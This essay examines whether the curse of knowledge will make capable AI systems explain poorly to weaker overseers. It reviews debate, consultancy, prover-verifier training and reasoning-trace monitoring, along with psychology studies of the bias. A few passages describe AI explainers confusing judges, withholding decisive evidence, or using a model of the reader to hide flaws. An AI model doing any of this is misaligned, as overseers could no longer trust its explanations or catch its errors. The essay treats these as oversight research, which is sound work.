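# Does the curse of knowledge mean that capable AI systems will explain poorly to weaker overseers?

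## The question and the argument behind it

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of better-informed people to overestimate how much less-informed people know or can work out. Psychologists study it as an error of judgment, but outside psychology it is better known as a reason why experts explain badly. Matuschak, in *Curse of knowledge*, attributes this to experts forgetting how a subject looks to a beginner. The idea now matters for AI supervision because several proposals for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors rely on the systems to explain their own work. If systems explain their work less well as they become more capable, those proposals will become less effective.

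In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, settled a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Take n points in the plane: how many pairs of them can lie exactly one unit apart? Erdős believed that the count could grow only a little faster than n, at most like n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for a fixed ε above zero. (The ε is minute, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in a version that mathematicians later worked out, but any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture.)

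No answer key existed, so somebody had to read the argument. OpenAI turned to outside mathematicians, and nine of them give their reactions side by side in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues. Daniel Litt, who had some familiarity with the number theory involved, reports that it did not take long to become convinced. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, reports lacking the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment, and comments on other matters instead. The proof was the same for both. (People had also polished the write-up with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so it is a flattering sample of how the model explains itself.)

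The question concerns Litt's position. An overseer is the human or AI model that must decide whether a more capable system's work is acceptable. The explainer is the person or AI system that gives the reasons for an answer, and the capability gap is the difference in problem-solving ability between overseer and explainer. Oversight is explanation-based when the overseer's verdict depends on reasons that come from the system under review or from one equally capable. Such oversight depends heavily on legibility, which is how well a given reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning. Legibility varies by reader, and the unit-distance proof was legible to Litt but much less so to Gowers.

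A capability gap is also different from an information gap, though experiments often use the second to stand in for the first. In a common test of these methods, the explainer has read a story and the judge has not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call this limit on the judge artificial in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, because they expect superhuman systems to differ from people in reasoning and creativity as well as in what they have read. An explainer can supply a missing fact in a sentence, but a judge who cannot follow forty lines of algebra does not gain that skill by hearing the result.

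### What oversight procedures ask of an explanation

The general problem is called scalable oversight, which LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* describes as reliably supervising the outputs of AIs "even as they become smarter than humans". *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much help the human needs. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and can judge others on sight even though they cannot perform them, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, a person may be unable to judge even an explained answer, because the behaviour is too hard to understand or the flaw is too subtle.

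Consultancy is the simplest procedure. One AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer, and a weaker judge, who may ask questions, decides whether it is right. The explanation has to let the judge tell a right answer from a wrong one without a rival explanation for comparison. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and experimenters usually make it harsh by assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since a person reads one model's answer, asks a few questions, and decides whether to accept it.

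In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Neither system has to give a complete explanation. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow a single line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, and can ignore other considerations such as beaches and weather. Critique is similar but requires less, since a model only has to point out a flaw in an answer clearly enough for somebody who missed it to see it.

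Prover-verifier training tries to make a model's explanations checkable while the model is still being trained. In the version described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small model (the verifier) learns to predict whether solutions are correct. A larger model (the prover) is rewarded in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in another for incorrect solutions that fool it. The training therefore aims for explanations that let a weaker model both accept correct work and reject incorrect work, properties that theorists call completeness and soundness.

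Other overseers read the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. The model does not write this text for the overseer's benefit. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) state in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that traces offer a path to oversight only if weaker monitors can spot the gaps and errors in them.

Irving and colleagues also formalize the role of an explanation by analogy with complexity theory. H is the judge, treated as a procedure with modest computing power that returns true or false, and q is the question. An unaided judge computes H(q). A judge with help can answer questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which holds when H returns true for some explanation x. Debate adds a reply y from an opponent, giving ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which holds when H returns true for some x whatever the opponent replies.

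Using ∃x means assuming that the explainer will find an explanation that works on this judge if one exists. An explainer under the curse of knowledge would instead choose an x that suits a stronger judge H′, so that H′(q, x) is true and H(q, x) is false. The overseer then rejects a correct answer, even though a usable explanation may well exist.

### The four premises

The claim that capable AI systems will explain poorly to weaker overseers, and that oversight will suffer for it, rests on four premises:

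1. Knowing more makes people misjudge what others know.
2. That misjudgment makes their explanations worse.
3. Capable AI systems share the cause.
4. Oversight protocols depend on the quality of explanations and do not correct for its loss.

Premise 1 is only about estimates of what other people know. A physicist who believes that most adults could define entropy has made the error, even without explaining anything to anyone. Psychologists can therefore measure the error without studying explanations, by comparing guesses about what other people know with what they actually know.

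Matuschak's sentence conflates this with premise 2, which is about behaviour and is more doubtful than it looks. A physicist with a very wrong idea of what the public knows may still lecture well, because the textbook is good or the students interrupt. Knowledge also helps people explain. Somebody who understands a proof knows which step matters most. Even if misjudging the audience does real harm, the expert could still, on balance, be the better person to ask.

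Premise 3 is a claim about causes, so a model's explaining badly is not by itself evidence for it. If human experts explain badly because they have forgotten being novices, that diagnosis doesn't obviously apply to a language model, which has no such memories to lose. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) follows the psychologists Birch and Bloom in defining the curse as the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less. This definition applies more easily to a language model, which might well have that difficulty. But a language model is also trained on far more text written by and for beginners than any human expert could read, and this could reduce the difficulty.

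Either half of premise 4 can fail on its own. An overseer who can check the result directly doesn't depend on the explanation. A protocol may also repair bad explanations as it goes, since a judge in a consultancy can ask what a term means and an opponent in a debate can restate a point that the other side muddled. Training on the judge's verdicts might also teach the explainer what that judge can follow. Irving and colleagues count on self-play training to bring debaters close to optimal play, which would include finding the x that works on H.

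The argument needs all four premises, so it fails if any one of them is false. Even then, overseers could face explanations they cannot use, for reasons unrelated to the curse of knowledge.

### Five reasons why an explanation can fail a weaker reader

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in a 166-page manuscript that its AI had drafted. Mathematicians believed the proof but learned little from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University: "The paper doesn't explain what parts are important."

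The curse of knowledge, in which a writer cannot tell what the reader will find hard, could explain the complaint, but other explanations fit equally well. The model may have had no usable record of which steps mattered, or its training may never have rewarded pointing them out. The reader has the same difficulty in each case, but a fix for one cause may do nothing about another.

Of the failures discussed here, only misjudging the reader is properly called the curse of knowledge. Zhang gives an example from a role-playing game. A character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said, and the language model playing the character mentions the mirror and the warehouse. The model could understand the Spanish and answered as if the character could too. The example shows the misjudgment but not how it harms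 an explanation, because the model was playing a part rather than teaching. Information about the reader should help, such as a description of what the reader knows, questions from the reader, or a trial run on someone at the reader's level.

Describing the reader to an explainer doesn't help if the explainer can't report its own steps. The original unit-distance proof used number fields from the maximal pro-3 extension, although the closely related pro-2 version makes the notation a bit simpler. Alon and colleagues found no clear reason for the choice. The only explanation in the model's chain of thought (its reasoning trace) is one line about possible "nuisances" with the pro-2 version. Gowers says that a lot of "actual thought" may go on behind each step the model displays.

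An overseer can look for ways to examine the model's internals, or can check the argument as it stands without asking how the model reached it. Kirchner and colleagues take the second approach. They distinguish explainability, an account of how the model reasoned, from legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution whatever reasoning produced it. Setting explainability aside matters little for a proof, since a valid proof establishes its theorem whether or not anyone knows why the model reasoned as it did. It would matter a great deal if the overseer wanted to know whether a model had rejected a loan applicant for an improper reason. The model's written reasoning might not reveal that reason, because Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite evidence that chains of thought can leave out factors that biased an answer.

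Capable systems sometimes explain poorly because nothing rewards clarity. As Roytburg and colleagues describe, developers train reasoning traces largely for the correctness of the final answer, so the traces may omit steps that the strong model can do without but a weaker reader needs. In an example from Kirchner and colleagues, a very capable system might write a highly efficient sorting program so terse that a human reviewer struggles to check it. Such a system may predict very well what the reviewer can follow, yet get no reward for writing more clearly. The remedy is to change the reward, for instance by favoring solutions that a weaker verifier can check.

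The subject may also be too hard for the reader, however well it is explained. Irving and colleagues observe that if AlphaZero, a Go program of superhuman strength, shows a move, nobody much weaker than AlphaZero can judge its quality, because the reason for the move is the whole tree of possible continuations. Clearer writing would not enable a novice to grasp that tree. The solution is to give the novice an easier task. A second copy of AlphaZero plays a countermove, the first copy answers, and so on to the end of the game, when even a novice can see which side has the higher score.

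Proof-checking software does something similar for mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was millions of lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result the next day, and that no paper in ordinary language came with it. The overseers had confirmation that the proof was correct but no explanation of why. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

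The Riemann proof may still be within reach of human readers, since an unreadable write-up is weak evidence that no readable one exists. Landymore reports that Alpöge did not try to keep the proof short and expects most of its length to turn out unnecessary. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, and human experts unpacked that proof within two weeks. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology describes it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

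The remaining possibility is that the explainer benefits when the reader is confused. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge, or to stall so as not to lose. A consultant who must defend the wrong answer to a question about a story has an obvious reason not to mention the passage that would settle it. One remedy is to add an opponent who has a motive to quote that passage.

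Another approach is to make the decision without relying on the explainer's prose. In the protocol of Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, only checks that the human carries out count as evidence. Suppose a model claims to have produced a conference schedule with no conflicts, and the schedule must meet J requirements. The organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model writes in its defence. Teaching the model more about the organiser is the natural cure for the curse of knowledge, but it could make matters worse here, because a model that can predict what a reader tends to overlook can use that to hide a flaw.

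## What the curse of knowledge is and how it is measured

The argument's first premise is that knowing more makes people misjudge what others know. Psychologists have tested this for about fifty years. The work began with the concern that a historian who knows how a war ended may be unable to see it as people saw it at the time.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003, first published in 1975) gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and asked them to give a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage. The others also read a sentence that said one of the four outcomes had occurred, and this was false for three in four of these groups.

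Students who had not read the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, people who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

That rise is not necessarily a mistake, because news of a British victory is some evidence of what British armies could do in the mountains, and Fischhoff accepts that readers might reasonably learn from it. The mistake appears when people try to ignore the news. Fischhoff asked a new group to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points too likely. Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher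 for it than classmates who had not been given one.

Hindsight bias is the error people make in judging their own earlier view, and the curse of knowledge is the error they make in judging other people's views. Fischhoff found that the two errors were nearly the same size, and suggested that people asked about others work out what they themselves would have said.

Knowing the ending also changed how relevant students found details in the rest of the passage. One such detail was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read no ending gave it 4.28, those who read of a British victory gave it 5.78, and those who read of a Gurka victory gave it 4.11. Informed students also expected uninformed ones to have found the same details important. This makes the error hard to undo, because certain details still stand out even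 after a person sets the outcome aside.

Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The success repeated the experiment in which people tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome, so it only indirectly supports the claim about other people. Christensen-Szalanski (1991) pooled earlier research on hindsight bias and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. Knowing the outcome therefore accounts for about 3% (0.17 squared) of the variation in people's answers.

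### Putting a number on the bias

Economists took an interest because their models of bargaining and trade usually assume that the better-informed side can predict what the other side will think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, turned the bias into a quantity that an experimenter can estimate. (They credit the name to a colleague, Robin Hogarth.)

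Let X be something uncertain, such as a company's earnings next year. Let I₀ be what the uninformed person knows and I₁ what the informed person knows, where I₁ contains everything in I₀ and something more. E(X|I₀) is then the best forecast of X from the smaller set of information, and E(X|I₁) is the best forecast from the larger one. The informed person's task is to forecast the uninformed person's forecast, and Camerer and colleagues model the answer as a weighted average:

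E[E(X|I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X|I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X|I₀)

The weight w measures the curse of knowledge. It is 0 when informed people have no bias and 1 when they behave as if everybody knew what they know.

A rational forecaster has w = 0. The informed person has all of I₀, so they can work out the forecast it supports and report that. Their extra information is relevant to X, but it doesn't affect what a person without it will conclude. Probability theorists call this the law of iterated expectations.

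Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company in the experiment, earned $3.66 a share in 1980. Suppose people who don't know this figure predict $3.40 on average, and an informed person guesses that they will predict $3.53 (both numbers are invented). The guess is 13 cents above the uninformed forecast, and the actual figure is 26 cents above it, so w = 0.13/0.26 = 0.5.

Camerer and colleagues show how a sensible person could make this error. The analyst's report on Diamond Shamrock said that an acquisition had lowered 1979 earnings by about 30 cents, to $3.37, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. A reader who knows the answer, $3.66, can add 30 cents to $3.37, get almost exactly that figure, and suppose that anybody would have done the same. To a reader who doesn't know the answer, the 30 cents is one detail among many. The British officers' caution had the same effect on Fischhoff's students.

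The measure also applies to Fischhoff's data. People who believe a report that something happened give it a probability of 100%, while the probabilities from people without the report average 25%, since there were four possible outcomes. The 8.7-point error is about 12% of that 75-point gap, so w is roughly 0.12.

To measure w where money was at stake, Camerer and colleagues first asked 51 students at the Wharton business school to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports written at the start of that year. Two months later they gave two groups of nine students the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added. These students traded assets with one another, and each asset paid a dividend equal to the first group's average prediction. Knowing the actual earnings therefore didn't help them, and could lose them money if it influenced the prices they accepted. In the Diamond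 Shamrock example, a trader with w = 0.5 would pay $3.53 for an asset that returned $3.40.

Prices settled between the uninformed prediction and the true figure, and statistical tests ruled out both w = 0 and w = 1. Another 31 students guessed the first group's predictions without seeing the true earnings, and their guesses showed no systematic error. This control ties the bias to seeing the true earnings rather than to a general difficulty with guessing what other students think.

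Another 32 students, from the University of Chicago, knew the true earnings and made the same guesses without trading. All of them could earn a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Thirteen of them also learned the right answer after every guess, but they did no better than the rest. The traders' estimates showed about half as much bias as those of the students who worked alone. Camerer and colleagues attribute this to the less biased traders, who made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers, so the others could learn from them.

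They conclude that markets reduce the bias but incentives and feedback do not. The experiment shows that the bias survives a small payment, but not whether it would have been larger without one, because every student who worked alone was offered the same dollar. Epley, Keysar and colleagues, in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, found that people's estimates of how others see things became less self-centred when they were paid for accuracy. The feedback result comes from comparing 13 people with 19, which could easily miss a moderate benefit. The finding that markets halved the bias is also somewhat uncertain, because it compares experienced traders at one university with students at another, and the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies.

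### Tunes, pictures and messages

The best-known demonstration is a 1990 experiment by the Stanford psychologist Elizabeth Newton. She asked people to tap out the rhythm of a familiar tune, such as "Happy Birthday", on a table while someone else tried to name it. According to Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, the tappers put the chance of success at 50%, but the listeners named only 3 tunes out of 120, or 2.5%. If the tapper's own certainty about the tune counts as 100%, then w, the weight on the tapper's own knowledge, is about 0.49. These figures are best treated as approximate because most readers get them from retellings of a doctoral dissertation.

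The usual explanation is that tappers hear the melody in their heads and cannot imagine the taps without it. But the story as people usually tell it includes no predictors who did not know the tune, so some of the tappers' overestimate could be optimism about how well a game will go.

Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, compared predictions by people who knew an answer with predictions by people who didn't. They showed 66 students short clips that flickered between two nearly identical photographs. In one clip, the only difference was a helicopter's shadow that appeared in just one of the photographs. Unaided, 20% of students spotted it. Students who had not been told the difference guessed that 30% of their classmates would find it, while those who had been told guessed 58%. Most of the informed students'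 overestimate therefore came with knowing the difference, although the uninformed students also guessed somewhat too high.

Thirteen of the 66 students found the difference without being told what it was. On average, they guessed that 63% of students would find it, slightly more than the students who had simply read the answer guessed. Students who never found it guessed 22%, almost exactly right. The students who found the difference had searched for it themselves only seconds earlier, so the forgetting that Matuschak blames cannot be the whole cause of their overestimate.

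People also fail to anticipate the problem. For one of the clips, students could give up a 50-cent bonus to learn the difference before making their prediction. Nineteen of the 66 did so, and none predicted well enough to earn anything. In a separate experiment with puzzles, 33 of 53 students chose to tie their own pay to a predictor who knew the solution, although predictors who did not know it earned more on average. Feedback reduced this mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues had 59 new students choose repeatedly between informed and uninformed predictors. When they began to reveal the true success rate after each choice, the share of students who picked informed predictors fell from 32% to 19% over four rounds. However, these students were learning whom to rely on, which is easier than learning to predict well while knowing the answer.

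In conversation, the same error leads speakers to think they have been clear when they have not. A research summary from the University of Chicago gives the example "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle". A speaker who means that the man is on the bicycle hears a pause after "woman", but the listener does not. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, describes a study of 40 pairs by the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly. When speakers thought their partner had understood them, the partner had misunderstood nearly half the time.

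Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes a version of this experiment in which speakers and listeners shared no language. Native Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans understood what they said in Chinese, even after learning that the listeners knew no Chinese. Zhang's role-playing model made a similar error when it let a character who knew no Spanish follow a conversation in Spanish. But the American listeners also overestimated how much they had understood, and they had no extra knowledge that could explain their error. Part of the illusion must have another source, perhaps a general belief that conversations succeed.

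The bias looks weakest in the setting closest to its textbook definition. In 2007 the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom published an experiment that tested adults on false beliefs, which researchers more often study in small children. Participants read about a girl who puts her violin in one container and leaves the room, after which her sister moves it. Those who knew the violin's new location thought the girl was more likely to look there first than those who did not, as long as she had a plausible reason to look there. When Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment in 2014, they found a much smaller effect.

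Adults may therefore be fairly good at keeping track of what another person has seen. The error was large with the pictures, where people had to judge how hard something is to notice or work out. An explainer needs this second skill at least as much as the first, since readers of a proof may have every line in front of them and still not see why it works.

### Overall level and relative difficulty

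A person can misjudge how well an audience will do overall, which items it will find harder, or both. Suppose a teacher expects 80% of a class to solve an easy problem and 60% to solve a hard one, but only 60% and 40% do. The teacher is too optimistic by 20 percentage points on both problems but still ranks them correctly by difficulty. Psychologists use "calibration" for accuracy about the overall level and "resolution" for accuracy about which items are harder.

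Resolution probably matters more for explaining. An explainer who overestimates everyone by the same amount can compensate with a blanket rule, such as spelling out more than seems necessary. That rule is little use to an explainer who can't tell which steps are hard, because the extra detail may go to the wrong steps.

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, measured both in four experiments. They used 40 trivia questions whose difficulty they knew from the answers of 100 other students. The share of correct answers ranged from 2% for the hardest question to 89% for the easiest, with an average of 44%. In the first experiment, 131 students answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. The students went through the whole list three times.

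| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average estimate of others' success | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Overestimate, in percentage points (calibration) | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Correlation of estimates with true difficulty (resolution) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Both kinds of accuracy got slightly worse. The students' own scores doubled, while their estimates of other people rose by four points. Trivia also seems likely to exaggerate the effect, since Christensen-Szalanski found that almanac questions, which similarly test general knowledge, can produce unusually large hindsight bias.

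In the second experiment, Tullis and Feder withheld the answers to half of the questions. On those questions, the students' average estimates stayed close to the truth in every round. On the questions with answers, the overestimate was larger from the start and grew over the rounds. This is good evidence that learning the answers raised the students' average estimates, because the same students made both sets of estimates.

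The results for resolution were different. It declined over the rounds whether or not students saw the answers, so some of the decline came from repetition rather than knowledge. At every stage, students ranked the questions more accurately when they had seen the answers. The likely reason, according to Loewenstein and colleagues, is that a surprising answer is a sign that few people will get the question right. They add that the opposite is true of the pictures and puzzles in their own experiments, where a solution that takes insight to find looks obvious once someone points it out.

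So knowledge can improve one part of a judgment while damaging another. Someone who knows the answers to a quiz will probably underestimate its difficulty, but may still be the best judge of which questions are hardest.

The effect of practice also depended on what the students did just before estimating. In the third experiment, they no longer had to answer each question first, and neither calibration nor resolution changed across the three rounds, although many students were still learning the answers. They still overestimated other people's knowledge when the answer was on the screen. Tullis and Feder suggest that producing an answer makes people think of their own ability, and that they then rely on that when estimating.

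### Why informed people overestimate others

The older explanation is that people fail to inhibit what they know. They start from their own view, adjust it for the other person's ignorance, and stop too early. If this is right, haste should make the bias worse, because adjusting takes time, and a reason to be accurate should make it smaller. Epley and colleagues found both effects. The account also implies that people will rely too much on their own experience, and increasingly so as they learn more.

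Another explanation is that when an answer comes quickly to mind, people take the question to be easy in itself, though it feels easy to them because of practice. If so, the bias should depend on this feeling of ease rather than on knowledge. People should expect a question that merely seems familiar to be easy for everybody, even if they cannot answer it themselves. Telling people to disregard the answer should do little to reduce the bias, since the feeling remains.

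Tullis and Feder prefer a third account, in which people lack good clues about how hard a question is for others. Before people have studied a question, their own speed and success at answering it are a reasonable guide to how others will do. Once they have learned the answers, they get every question right quickly, so their own experience no longer separates hard questions from easy ones. They realise this and rely on their experience less, but they have nothing better to use. If Tullis and Feder are right, suppressing one's own knowledge should not improve these predictions, but information about the audience should.

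To compare these accounts, Tullis and Feder estimated how strongly each student's own success and speed predicted both the student's judgments of difficulty and the true difficulty. In the first experiment, students relied too heavily on their own experience at the start, but over the three rounds their reliance fell faster than the usefulness of that experience. Both the inhibition account and the ease account imply that reliance would fall more slowly than usefulness.

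The fourth experiment, with 352 students, tested the point directly. Students studied some questions up to three times and others not at all, so their own knowledge was a poor guide to other people's. Half answered each question before estimating its difficulty, and the other half estimated first. Those who estimated first relied less on their own experience, with a weight of 0.48 against 0.55, but their rankings were no better. The correlation with true difficulty was 0.47 in one group and 0.48 in the other.

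This counts against the idea that people would judge difficulty well if only they could put their own knowledge out of mind. It is weaker evidence that they already manage to do so. In both groups, students gave their own experience much more weight than the roughly 0.35 it merited, as the inhibition account predicts. The experimenters had changed that weight only a little, and a larger change might have had more effect. Tullis and Feder also say they cannot tell from their data which explanation of the overestimate in level is correct, and that overestimate is the error most people mean by the curse of knowledge.

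Which explanation is right matters because each suggests a different remedy. If people could inhibit their knowledge by trying harder, warnings should work, but mostly they don't. Tullis and Feder cite one study in which an explicit warning about the bias had no effect, and another in which instructions to concentrate on the other person's perspective also failed. They cite a third, on accounting decisions, in which rewards and penalties made no difference, so the benefit Epley and colleagues found from incentives may not carry over to every task. Predictions do improve significantly, however, when predictors learn something about what a specific person has experienced.

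### What the first premise can bear

The experiments support a modest version of the premise, but not a large and universal bias. People who learn the answer to something tend to overestimate how many others know it or could find it. The size of the error depends heavily on the task, with w at about 0.12 for Fischhoff's historical and clinical cases and near 0.5 for the tapped tunes. The false-belief studies suggest that the error may be close to zero in some settings.

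They also don't establish that knowledgeable people are worse at telling which parts of a subject are hard. On trivia, knowing the answers helped people tell which questions were hard.

Another limit is that nearly all of this knowledge was a single fact, such as an earnings figure or the location of a missing shadow, which participants had learned within the hour. They were no more skilled than the people whose answers they predicted. The experiments therefore measured the effect of an information gap, and applying the results to a gap in ability takes an extra assumption. The error might be smaller in real experts, who have often watched beginners struggle, but it might also be larger. Tullis and Feder point out that their students could easily trace what they knew to the study session, whereas people outside the laboratory have to work out which parts of their knowledge are unusual. They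 expect more bias in students who have forgotten where they learned the answers.

People can greatly overestimate how clear their messages are and still be understood. Discover quotes a study of sarcasm in email in which senders were consistently too confident that readers would catch their tone. Readers still interpreted 84% of the messages correctly, and the researchers caution against concluding that people convey sarcasm badly.

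## Whether human experts explain worse than less expert people

The senders of sarcastic emails misjudged their readers, but most readers still understood the emails. The argument's second premise is that misjudging an audience usually makes an explanation worse, so that experts, who misjudge more, explain worse. A full test would measure what experts believe about beginners, what they tell the beginners, and what the beginners can do afterwards. Most studies measure only one or two of these.

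### Which algebra problems pupils find hard

The expert blind spot is the tendency of people who know a subject well to misjudge which steps or forms of a problem learners find harder than others. Knowing the answers to trivia questions helped people rank them by difficulty, but in school algebra, more knowledge seems to make people's rankings less accurate.

*Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000) gives the example of Ted, a waiter, who multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips, and finds that he earned $81.90. How much does he make per hour? As an equation, this is x · 6 + 66 = 81.90, and the answer is $2.65. Pupils at an urban high school, who had taken algebra or were finishing their first year of it, did much better on stories of this kind than on equations. A mathematician might well expect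 the opposite, since nobody has to translate a story before solving an equation.

| Form of the algebra problem | Solved correctly, first test (76 pupils) | Solved correctly, second test (171 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Story, such as Ted's wages | 59% | 60% |
| The same sum in words, with no story | 54% | 48% |
| Equation | 37% | 29% |

Pupils seldom turned the story into an equation. More often they worked backwards, subtracting the $66 in tips from $81.90 and dividing the remaining $15.90 by 6. Working backwards and guessing-and-checking gave the right answer about 70% of the time, while manipulating symbols worked about half the time. Pupils gave no answer to 30% of the equations.

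Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers*, asked 48 trainee secondary teachers to rank six problems from easiest to hardest. Three took the forms in the table, and three were arithmetic versions, in which the unknown is the result, as in (81.90 − 66)/6 = x. Trainees with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve problems in words, when pupils actually learn to solve problems in words first.

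*Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge* (Lo, 2006) reports the size of the effect. It repeats the ranking task and compares the results with those of the original study. In the original study, the average score was 0.72 for 16 trainees with advanced mathematics and 0.48 for 13 with less, where 1 means that a trainee's ranking exactly matched the order that puts equations first. Lo gave 40 new trainees an algebra test and split them at the median score. The rankings of 18 of the 20 high scorers were statistically compatible with the equations-first order, compared with 11 of the 20 low scorers. This test is lenient with only six problems to rank, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

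It is less clear that knowing more mathematics caused the error. Lo notes that the trainees with more mathematics in the original study had also taken fewer courses on how to teach it, so they may have lacked training rather than known too much. Experts may also have absorbed the error from textbooks, since Nathan and Koedinger found that teachers' and researchers' predictions closely matched the order in which textbooks present the material.

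The usual account of the curse of knowledge also fits these rankings badly. Someone who found all of this algebra trivial and judged difficulty by their own experience should rank the story and the equation as about equally hard. The advanced trainees held a mistaken theory of how people learn algebra. If so, showing them pupils' results would be a fairly simple remedy.

Teaching experience doesn't guarantee that teachers will discover this. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a survey in which practising teachers ranked the same kinds of problem by difficulty. The rankings of 39 high-school teachers had no relationship to pupils' results (a rank correlation of 0). These teachers reasoned that equations would be easiest because they were "pure math". The rankings of 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics at university, matched pupils' results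 well, with a correlation of 0.73. But middle-school teachers also see more of their pupils' informal methods, because they teach pupils before algebra becomes routine, and this alone might explain their success.

Nathan and colleagues see the same error in the "New Math", an American school reform that began in the 1950s. Mathematicians rebuilt the curriculum on set theory and number theory, the foundations that universities use, because they believed pupils would understand the subject if they saw its logical structure. The reform failed. Critics complained about both the emphasis on formal notation and how little preparation teachers had received, so the blind spot alone can't explain the failure.

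### Predicting how beginners will do

eLearning Industry's *The Cognitive Load Mistake Most Subject Matter Experts Make In Training* describes a 1999 experiment by the Stanford researcher Pamela Hinds, in which experts, intermediate users and novices estimated how long a beginner would need for a complex task. The experts' estimates were far too low, and the intermediate users' estimates were the closest.

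Hinds also tried to correct the experts. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, Hinds asked them in one attempt to think back to when they were learning the skill, and in another gave them a list of problems that beginners commonly run into. Neither helped. Yet PBS's *The science of smart* reports that the psychologist Roger Buehler got better estimates from computer programmers by asking them to recall their own experience as learners. The tasks were different, and the memories may have been too. A programmer who remembers losing a week to a particular bug has more to base an estimate on than someone who remembers only that learning was hard.

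Experience with actual learners may help more. Hellmann and Nückles (2013), in *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, gave ten mathematics tasks to 34 trainee teachers and 13 teachers who had taught for an average of 13 years. The two groups solved about the same share of the tasks, so they differed in experience rather than mathematical skill. Both groups then estimated how many pupils in a ninth-grade class would succeed.

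Half of the tasks had an ordinary layout. The other half had layouts meant to help beginners, such as angle sizes written on the diagram instead of scattered around the page, a worked example, or a solution broken into steps. Ninth-graders solved 44% of the ordinary tasks and 51% of the redesigned ones. The trainees expected 60% and 58%, so they overestimated both and did not foresee that the redesign would help.

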